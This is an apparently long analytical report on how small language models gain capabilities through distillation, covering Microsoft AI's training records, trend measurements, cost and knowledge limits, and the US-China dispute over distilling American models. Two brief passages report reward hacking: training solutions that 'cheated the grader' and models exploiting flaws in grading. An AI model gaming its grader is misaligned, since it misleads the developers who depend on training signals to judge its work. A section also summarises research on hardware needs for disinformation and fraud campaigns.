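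Microsoft AI first used this method to rescue failed runs. Small numerical differences between the software that generated the solutions and the software that trained the model could build up until performance collapsed. Going back to a slightly earlier version often didn't help, because the damage had begun long before it became visible. Training a fresh copy on the saved solutions kept the skill and discarded the damaged parameters. It also let Microsoft AI leave out solutions that had cheated the grader and move what the model had learned to a newer base model.

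Solutions from several late stages of training were better for teaching the student than solutions from the final stage alone, while solutions from very early stages made the student worse. In the parity puzzle, by contrast, the teacher's partly wrong answers contained the useful signal. Microsoft AI suspects that the mixture helped because it was more varied and left the student more room to explore when reinforcement learning resumed.

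Microsoft AI trained the released model, MAI-Thinking-1, to imitate three specialist models. It had trained the specialists from the same starting point by reinforcement learning: one for science, mathematics and contest programming, another for software engineering and tool use, and a third for helpfulness and safety. Solutions from the first specialist made up 89 per cent of the tokens in the imitation stage, and a short round of reinforcement learning followed. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also lists internal models used to write out reasoning to accompany human answers, and one used to train the released model to reason about safety.

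All three specialists were the same size as their student. A teacher in such a chain can even be smaller than its student. Earlier generations of Microsoft AI's model used 23 billion parameters per token, so solutions saved from one of them could have helped to teach the version that uses 35 billion. The Qwen team also had its previous generation of models write text for Qwen3. The older model supplies the results of training that the newer one has not yet had. Bao and colleagues' results with teachers of the student's own size also suggest that the student benefits from the teacher's extra training rather than its size.

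A developer can therefore truthfully deny having an outside teacher even though its model learned almost everything about reasoning from another model's text. The claim about large models depends on which model started the chain. Microsoft's chain began with a large model that learned by trial and error on problems with known answers.

### AI-written text in web data

The evidence from MAI-Thinking-1 is weaker if its pre-training text included other models' reasoning. Microsoft AI tried to keep such text out by scoring web pages with an AI-text detector, looking by hand for sites with a lot of AI-written text, and removing those sites. It also excluded Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and training data.

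The text may well still contain reasoning traces. People now post them all over the web, in discussions, examples and collections of training data. Microsoft AI's web data runs up to September 2025, a year after OpenAI released o1 and eight months after DeepSeek released R1. Its PDFs run up to December 2025. A detector has to find traces even when someone has edited them or copied only a part.

Even a filter with a low error rate could let through a lot of AI-written text. The model read about 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text. If one token in a thousand came from AI-written pages that the filter had missed, that would be 4.5 billion tokens. This equals about 800,000 solutions of 5,600 tokens each, and DeepSeek trained its small students on 800,000 examples. The comparison overstates the likely effect, because most AI-written pages contain no long reasoning, and a model learns less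 from examples scattered through trillions of other tokens than from the same examples concentrated in one training set. Still, filtering that leaves the text 99.9 per cent clean does not rule out that the model learned from AI-written text.

Code may be the larger gap, because it made up 16.4 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens and included commits and pull requests up to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. The code filters that Microsoft AI describes remove files generated by ordinary software tools, but they are not designed to recognise a function or an explanation that an AI assistant wrote.

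The model's behaviour during training gives some evidence that it learned to reason by trial and error. One AIME problem requires the sum of three values of a constant. An early version of the model guessed at candidates by combining numbers in the problem, and answered 704. A later version derived four candidates, tested each against a condition in the problem, rejected one and gave the correct answer, 240. In software tasks, the model similarly went from simple checks to writing and running tests of its own code.

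These examples show that reinforcement learning made careful checking more common, but not where the model first learned it, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that is rare at the start. The model could have learned it from leaked reasoning traces, or equally from people correcting themselves on mathematics forums. If it came from leaked traces, MAI-Thinking-1 had some help from outside teachers, though far less than a model trained directly on hundreds of thousands of their solutions.

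### A small model made from the large one

MAI-Thinking-1 is evidence that a model can become capable without an outside teacher, but it is large in both parameters and training compute, so it provides little evidence about whether a small model could do the same. The coding model Microsoft released the same day is more relevant to that question.

According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), the coding model has 137 billion parameters, and its training started from MAI-Thinking-1's mid-training checkpoint. MAI-Thinking-1 has seven times as many parameters, so Microsoft AI must have shrunk the checkpoint somehow. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), which covers the successor released in August, confirms this by calling the starting point a "compressed" checkpoint with 5 billion active parameters.

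The details of the compression are less clear. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) lists "RKLD synthetic data" from internal models among the mid-training data. RKLD probably stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the reversed distillation loss described earlier. If so, the small model inherited parameters from the large one and also learned from a Microsoft teacher token by token. It was then trained on about 2 million synthetic tasks and with reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 simulated environments.

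| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 46.0 | 54.8 |

The small model scores nearly as well as the large one on these tests, and clearly better on Terminal-Bench. The comparison is rough because Microsoft AI ran the small model's software tests inside GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant it was trained for, but gave the large model only a simple set of tools. The small model had also been trained more on tasks of this kind. Assuming it has the same 5 billion active parameters as its successor, it needs about 10 billion FLOP per token, a seventh of what the large model needs. But it still needs a lot of memory. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* recommends a device with more than 120 gigabytes of memory for running the successor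 locally.

This is the pattern Karpathy described, but Microsoft's publicity makes it easy to miss. *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Microsoft AI, 2026) says that the company trained the model "from the ground up" without distillation from third-party models. That is consistent with the model card, because the larger model was Microsoft's own, but "from the ground up" is true only of the two models together.

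The small model may also have had an outside teacher, depending on how one reads the documents. In the June data summary, Microsoft AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 among the models that helped prepare training data. That work was mostly labelling and sorting, but it included writing descriptions of public code. If the small model trained on those descriptions, it learned from OpenAI's models to that extent. In August, Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) stated that the successor did not train directly on text written by any publicly available model, and the summary for MAI-Thinking-1 has the same wording. Neither statement covers the June model, on which the successor partly depends.

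Microsoft AI came close to having the missing case, a small model trained without a larger one. To compare designs and mixtures of text with less compute, it trained a ladder of models with the same architecture in different sizes and measured how well they predicted new text. One has 4 billion active parameters out of 100 billion and the next has 6.1 billion out of 159 billion, so the coding model's size falls between theirs. Training a model of this size on the full 33.55 trillion tokens, with the same reinforcement learning, would show what the compressed checkpoint contributed. By the usual rule, pre-training and mid-training a model with 5 billion active parameters would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the amount for MAI-Thinking-1.

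Microsoft could afford that, but it already had a large model to compress, so its choice doesn't test the strong version of the claim. A fair test might also need a different mixture of training text, because a small model that failed on the large model's mixture might do better on one chosen for its size. In one of Microsoft AI's comparisons, models with 5 billion active parameters predicted science text better after training on a mixture with extra science, while models with 23 billion predicted it better after training on a mixture with more code. The company suspects that two of the science sources were too repetitive to keep helping the larger model.

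### What companies do not disclose

Many of the most widely used models have no published training record, so outsiders have to infer how they were made. In December 2024, Epoch AI used GPT-4o's speed and price to estimate that it had about 200 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. It warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charging $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Epoch AI also thought that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each probably learned from a larger model.

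Speed and price can show that a model is small, but not how it became capable, because a small model trained on a lot of ordinary text would be as fast and cheap to run as a distilled one. If Epoch AI's guess is right, phi-4's teacher, GPT-4o, had a larger teacher of its own, and a list of direct teachers would understate how much phi-4 depended on large models. If the guess is wrong, GPT-4o might have become capable without a larger teacher.

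The companies that publish their methods are not a representative sample. A company that has avoided outside teachers can advertise this, as Microsoft does to business customers who care where training data came from. But a company that has trained on a competitor's outputs has reasons not to disclose it, especially if the competitor forbids the practice. Counts of disclosed cases would therefore reflect what companies like to publish more than how often a teacher was necessary.

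Other kinds of help are harder still to record. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot AI used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. A student model trained this way may never be given a teacher's solutions, even though another model set its tasks and the criteria for success. The forms that Microsoft AI fills in for the European market include a question about which models generated synthetic data. Its answers list internal "teachers" for mathematics, science and software engineering but not their sizes, so readers may be unable to tell whether the teachers were larger than the model they helped train.

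## Trend measurements: how soon a frontier capability runs on small hardware

Even when a company does not disclose how it made a model, outsiders can test the model and note its release date. In 2025 Epoch AI used such data to measure how far small models trail the frontier, meaning the best models available at the time. It considered only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that fit on a single consumer graphics card. On average they trailed by six to twelve months:

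| Measure | Average lag, months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On LM Arena, users choose between two models' answers. The Artificial Analysis index combines many tests, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the first three figures are not independent.

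A graphics card's memory has to hold the model's parameters, a cache of the text so far and some supporting software. Epoch AI assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 gigabytes for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes for the software. Under these assumptions, an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes and cost less than $2,500, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters, and the older RTX 4090 can hold one with about 27 billion. Long reasoning lowers the limit, because a 20,000-token answer needs about 15 gigabytes of cache. By the same formula, that leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090, unless the developer compresses the cache. To measure the lag, Epoch AI fitted one line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, and took the average distance between the two.

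Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, but a later comparison fits the same range. In April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5's release, Artificial Analysis reported that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 equalled GPT-5 at its medium setting.

The lag of a single model can depend a lot on the test. In Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's phi-4 scored 57.5 on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, a level the frontier had passed only three months earlier. On LM Arena it scored 1,258, below the 1,275 of a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which put it at least 18 months behind. It beat a version of GPT-4o, its teacher, on GPQA Diamond (57.5 against 49) but trailed it by 85 points on LM Arena. LM Arena has weaknesses too, since it measures only what users like. Still, Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in ordinary use may be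 somewhat longer.

Frontier models are not always large, so a lag behind the frontier is also not quite the same as a lag behind large models. Epoch AI's list of frontier models includes o3-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small reasoning model and which had the best GPQA Diamond score on the list when it appeared in January 2025. Epoch AI reported in a 2024 article that parameter counts rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and tenfold again in GPT-4, then fell about tenfold. The reasons it gives for the fall include distillation, longer training, the surge in users after ChatGPT, which made running costs matter more, and reasoning models, which need to write many tokens quickly. By its estimates, GPT-4 was 45 times as large as the biggest model that fits on an RTX 5090, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only five and ten times as large.

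### Open weights do not make a model small

Open-weight models as a group are closer to the frontier than the ones that fit on a graphics card. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score to when that open-weight model's parameters became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. The gap grows until the next open release, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro it had reached 93 days by 3 December. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and the same caveat applies to Epoch AI's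 lags.

Both of the new models are very large. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them on each token. At Epoch AI's 0.54 bytes per parameter, it would take up about 594 gigabytes, so storing the parameters alone would require nineteen RTX 5090 cards. Releasing such a model makes its capabilities available to anyone with enough hardware, but is not evidence that a small model can have them.

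In a forecast that AI Engineer (2026) published, Ahmad Osman, who runs models on his own hardware, expects a more efficient model to match the abilities of GLM 5.2, a large open Chinese model, on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, by late 2027. He distinguished this from GLM 5.2 itself fitting on the card.

### The falling cost of a given score

Cost is another way to measure how quickly a capability becomes easy to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different times over three years, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold fall each year:

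(1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 0.079 ≈ 1/13

In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for four hundredths of a cent, about 725 times less. This drop is much faster than average because costs fall fastest just after a score is first reached. They fall by 66 per cent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. The rate also varies by subject, with games the slowest at 7- to 10-fold a year and mathematics the fastest at 16- to 19-fold.

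A 13-fold fall in cost does not mean that models became 13 times smaller. The cost of an answer is

cost per answer = price per token × tokens per answer

A company can lower the price with a smaller model, but also with shorter answers, better chips or a lower profit margin. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall in price at 5- to 10-fold and attributes it to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. In an earlier analysis of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found annual falls of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance.

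Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly across the whole market. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a measure of capability based on public benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by only about 40 per cent a year, and Zhu did not establish any fall in the price per completed task. These results do not contradict Roodman and Bye's, because Zhu averages over models at all prices, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each capability level. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

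Zhu shows that the prices of existing models barely moved, and that most of the decline came in a few months when new models appeared. Some of these new models, such as GPT-5 mini and nano, were the small members of a family, which fits the pattern of large models first and small ones later. But they also included DeepSeek-R1, which is very large, so a cheap new model need not be small.

Zhu also tested how much contaminated benchmarks might distort the result, since a model can score well on questions that were in its training data. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs of contamination. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it sharply reduced the estimated fall in price under two of three ways of handling measurement error. Contamination can also distort a lag measured in months, because a few extra points can make a small model appear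 to match a much more recent frontier model.

### Why a lag does not reveal its cause

A more direct measure of shrinkage is the number of parameters needed for a given score. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. The effective count is the smallest number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to match its performance. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density on five benchmarks doubled about every 3.3 months, so the size needed for a given performance fell about 12-fold a year. The paper notes that this rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

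In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) found a similar rate using data on more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each date, Puri took the models whose average score on six tests was above a given threshold and found their 25th-percentile size. At a threshold of 35 per cent, this size fell about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the best model on it averaged only 52 per cent, so the result provides little evidence about the most advanced abilities.

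These rates are enough to produce a lag like the one Epoch AI found, whether or not small models learn from the frontier models they catch up with. Suppose a frontier model has 200 billion parameters, as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4o, and a graphics card can hold 40 billion. Fitting the same capability on the card then requires a fivefold reduction in parameters, or about 2.3 halvings. At 3.3 months per halving, that takes 7.7 months, close to the measured lag of 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond. The same lag would appear if better data and training methods improved models of every size at the same pace, because a small model starts lower and reaches any given score later.

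This calculation does not rule out distillation, which may be part of why density rises so quickly. Epoch AI attributes the short lag to distillation, rapid scaling by developers of open models, and better graphics cards. Moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch AI's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters, which at the rate above shortens the lag by almost two months.

The same problem affects estimates of training compute. Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If such an estimate counts a distilled model's training but not its teacher's, some of the apparent saving is compute that was used to train the teacher. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how developers trained each small model, which the trend data do not include.

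### Facts take up space

Factual knowledge seems to shrink much less than reasoning does. The following models in Epoch AI's data all scored about 60 on GPQA Diamond, where careful reasoning can make up for some missing knowledge, but their scores on the broader MMLU-Pro differ widely:

| Model | Released | Parameters, billions | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | undisclosed | 60.0 | 77.0 |
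| Qwen3 14B | April 2025 | 15 | 60.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained by DeepSeek on R1's outputs | May 2025 | 8.2 | 61.0 | 74.0 |
| Xiaomi MiMo | June 2025 | 7.8 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Tencent Hunyuan 7B | August 2025 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 57.8 |
| Tencent Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 | 61.1 | 51.9 |

Size explains only part of the difference, since DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored about 16 points more than others of nearly the same size. MMLU-Pro also tests reasoning, so tests of pure recall give a clearer answer.

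Allen-Zhu and Li, whose theory of averaged networks came up earlier, later estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on artificial facts, for which researchers can calculate exactly how much information there is to learn. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

Another estimate, of 3.6 bits per parameter, would give 3.6 gigabytes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains why cleverer training cannot remove such a limit. A model can infer that a university probably dates from the last five centuries, but that leaves about 500 possible founding years, and recording the right one takes about 9 bits. The 2 gigabytes are also an upper limit, because the model needs parameters for language and reasoning as well, and a fact has to appear in training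 often enough for the model to learn it. Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

Li tested whether newer models hold more facts for their size, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero and well below the 0.0129 expected from the density trend.

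Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes the link with size look closer than it is. But *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also found that recall rises with the logarithm of size, in 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, although the fit was looser. Llama models did better than expected for their size, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse, so training still makes some difference.

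In both studies, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did. A model like Ergo can therefore hold far more facts than a 55-billion-parameter model while using about as much compute per token, but it needs enough memory to hold all 1.1 trillion parameters. Li also used recall to estimate the sizes of closed models, and estimated that several were larger than the largest open model. This fits Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that frontier models would soon grow again, though Li's estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

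Small models recall far fewer facts than large ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, with more than one verified answer each. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the verified answers 5.48 per cent of the time on average, while the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.38 per cent of the time. Comparing an average with a best score exaggerates the gap somewhat. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the share of facts that a model had not stored at all fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. The best frontier models had stored 95 to 98 per cent.

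A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. The same frontier models failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts when they answered directly, and 11 to 12 per cent when they reasoned first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that less capable models gain the most from reasoning. A small model can therefore partly make up for its weakness by writing more tokens, but it needs a search tool for facts it never stored, as Karpathy expected of his hypothetical small model.

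Small models can look much stronger in mathematics and code than on other tasks. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that matched or beat several open models with 30 to 560 billion parameters on reasoning tests, but remained clearly behind large general models on tests that depend on knowledge. Hard new exams can show a similar weakness. Mistral's small reasoning model solved most of AIME 2024 but only about 6 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

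There is less evidence on long tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. According to Osman's talk at AI Engineer, no model that people could run at home worked well in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code until the summer of 2025, when one appeared that needed four graphics cards. A year later, a better model needed only one. The talk shows that small models have become usable for such work, but Osman gave no success rates, so it doesn't show how far they trail the frontier. Microsoft's MAI-Code-1-Flash has a score on Terminal-Bench, but the model is too large for a consumer card.

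### Harmful uses on modest hardware

Some harmful uses depend more on fluent writing or a convincing voice than on rare facts, so a model's limited knowledge hinders them little. Puri estimated the hardware needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, assuming models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri started from real cases, such as an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum, and divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio. Puri then measured the computation each type required on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions to get a range.

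Most of the campaigns could run on a single V100 GPU or on an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed even the upper estimates for all the campaigns. These estimates cover only computing power, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns.

Experiments with people provide some of that missing evidence. In one that Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. In others, people recognised fake images and voices only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The image generator had fewer than a billion parameters, and some of the voice generators had fewer than 10 million. These specialised generators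 were small from the start, so they are examples of dangerous small models but not of a frontier capability that later became available in a smaller model.

Puri also measured the computing power needed for legitimate work, including protein research, speech transcription and training recommendation systems. Each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a hardware limit strict enough to prevent the campaigns would also stop the legitimate work.

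## The dispute over Chinese developers' use of American models

Trend data cannot show whether followers keep pace because they learn from the leading models. Nobody has tested this directly by closing those models to everyone else and seeing whether the followers stall or only slow down. In 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models on a very large scale. The dispute that followed is largely about how well those developers would do without that training.

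### Accusations, denials and government measures

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. As the Taipei Times (2026) reported, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American work and to train the successor to R1.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's terms of service forbid this, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

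| Company | Alleged exchanges | Capabilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording answers on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning with tools, software engineering, long tasks |

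These are Anthropic's own counts, which SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified.

*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), issued by China's Ministry of Commerce on 27 July, calls the accusations baseless and says they apply a double standard because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies. That argument is weak, because a developer can learn from an earlier American model or add a new teacher late in training. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

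The American government responded mostly with warnings. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish such campaigns. The White House science office issued a memo on them the next day, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In July the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions, and the president's science adviser accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models'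 secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

By October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the April bill, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The government did announce tighter limits on chip sales to China that month, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation. Reuters also reported that Chinese officials had told American officials in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no concrete commitments.

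### The case for heavy dependence

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress depends on American models. None of these statements estimates how good the Chinese models would have been without this extraction. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer because it supports limits on chip exports to China, and those limits look less like a failure if American models caused China's rapid progress.

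The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, makes a more careful claim in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It describes the loss of ability in distillation as minimal, but adds that the student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can obtain and how much compute is available to train it. Distillation therefore reduces the compute a developer needs but does not eliminate it.

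SCSP also measures the gap between the countries, using an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The lead had widened to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison it was 5, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP acknowledges that these figures do not show why the gap narrowed. The gap was smallest more than a year before Anthropic's accusations, though OpenAI already suspected DeepSeek of distillation at that time.

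CNAS explains how a fairly small amount of teacher text could have a large effect. A model that has imitated good solutions solves more problems during reinforcement learning, so it can also learn from harder ones. If imitation raised the success rate in the earlier example from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts would rise from 1.6 to 56 per cent. American models can also clean training data and grade a student's attempts.

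CNAS adds that the Chinese developers are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and that distilling on this scale would be a remarkable strategic error if it did not help them. This is a good reason to think that American models are useful to them, but it does not show that they would stop making progress without those models, because they would also distill just to save a few months.

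### The case for a slowdown

Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that American models help Chinese developers but do not determine how good the Chinese models become. He writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers use text from a teacher model mainly early on, to get their own model to start reasoning or to introduce it to a new field. A typical set has about a million prompts with high-quality answers. The developer then still has to generate and filter more examples and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning.

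In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so another company's model cannot supply them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and the follower has to supply that compute itself. As reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final ability, the early gain from distillation should matter less. A follower also cannot see a closed model's probabilities for each token, so it cannot use Claude for the kind of on-policy distillation that worked well for Qwen.

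Rivals' models can still contribute to reinforcement learning by grading attempts, and DeepSeek allegedly used Claude partly for this. But if all 150,000 exchanges had been grades, with 16 attempts per problem, they would have covered fewer than 10,000 problems. By comparison, Microsoft AI collected over 5 million mathematics and science problems for MAI-Thinking-1. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment, and that a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much to use as a grader throughout training.

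Lambert also disputes that followers need access to the best model. Developers of fully open models have struggled to improve their results by switching to the strongest teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. If the same is true for Chinese developers, cutting off access to only the newest American models would do them little harm. But MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude suggests its engineers thought a newer teacher was worth trying. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3, a view that contradicts the White House accusation.

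Others reach similar conclusions from different evidence. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, says distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely. Toner adds that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. Fedasiuk expects that ending distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, because R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning and Moonshot developed its own methods for coordinating many agents. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

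### Human experts as the alternative teacher

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that American developers also learn from a stronger source, human experts. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. American developers train on that work, and Chinese developers train on the resulting models. China also has plenty of experts, so Millidge expects its developers could quickly build a similar industry if they had to.

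CNAS, by contrast, takes China's relatively undeveloped market for expert data as a sign that Chinese developers depend on American models. But the market may be undeveloped because models are so much cheaper than experts, as Millidge suggests. At GPT-4o's 2024 price, a 10,000-token solution cost 10 cents, while Mendes and colleagues report that an expert's solution costs $1,000 or more. At a price ratio of at least 10,000 to one, Chinese developers would buy few human solutions whether or not those solutions would be enough for their needs.

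They could also use their own models. Millidge describes a simple method in which a model attempts each problem many times, the developer keeps the best solutions, and the model trains on those before trying again. Suppose that it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, so that one good solution takes 10 million tokens on average. For a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters, 100,000 such solutions would take

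100,000 × 10 million × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 2 per cent of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the compute needed rises to about 18 times that of R1's training, and it makes more sense to buy expert solutions or start with easier problems. So a follower needs little compute to replace a teacher for problems at the edge of its ability, but far more for those well beyond it. The calculation also assumes that a program can check the answers, which is harder for open-ended work.

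Millidge adds that finding a first success is rarely what limits reinforcement learning. Developers have more trouble building varied practice tasks, preventing models from exploiting flaws in the grading, and making the training software work. American models can help with some of this. Anthropic says Chinese developers may also be using Claude to create tens of thousands of practice tasks. Without that help, people would take longer to build the tasks, but nothing suggests that they couldn't.

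### How much text the exchanges contain

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so the exchanges in the February allegations would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table applies the same assumption to each company and compares the results with R1's fine-tuning set, which CNAS puts at 6.4 billion tokens, and with the 33.55 trillion tokens that Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on before reinforcement learning.

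| Company | Tokens, billions | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set | Share of MAI-Thinking-1's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5–3.75 | 0.2–0.6 | about 0.01% or less |
| Moonshot AI | 34–85 | 5–13 | 0.1–0.3% |
| MiniMax | 130–325 | 20–51 | 0.4–1.0% |
| Alibaba | 288–720 | 45–113 | 0.9–2.1% |

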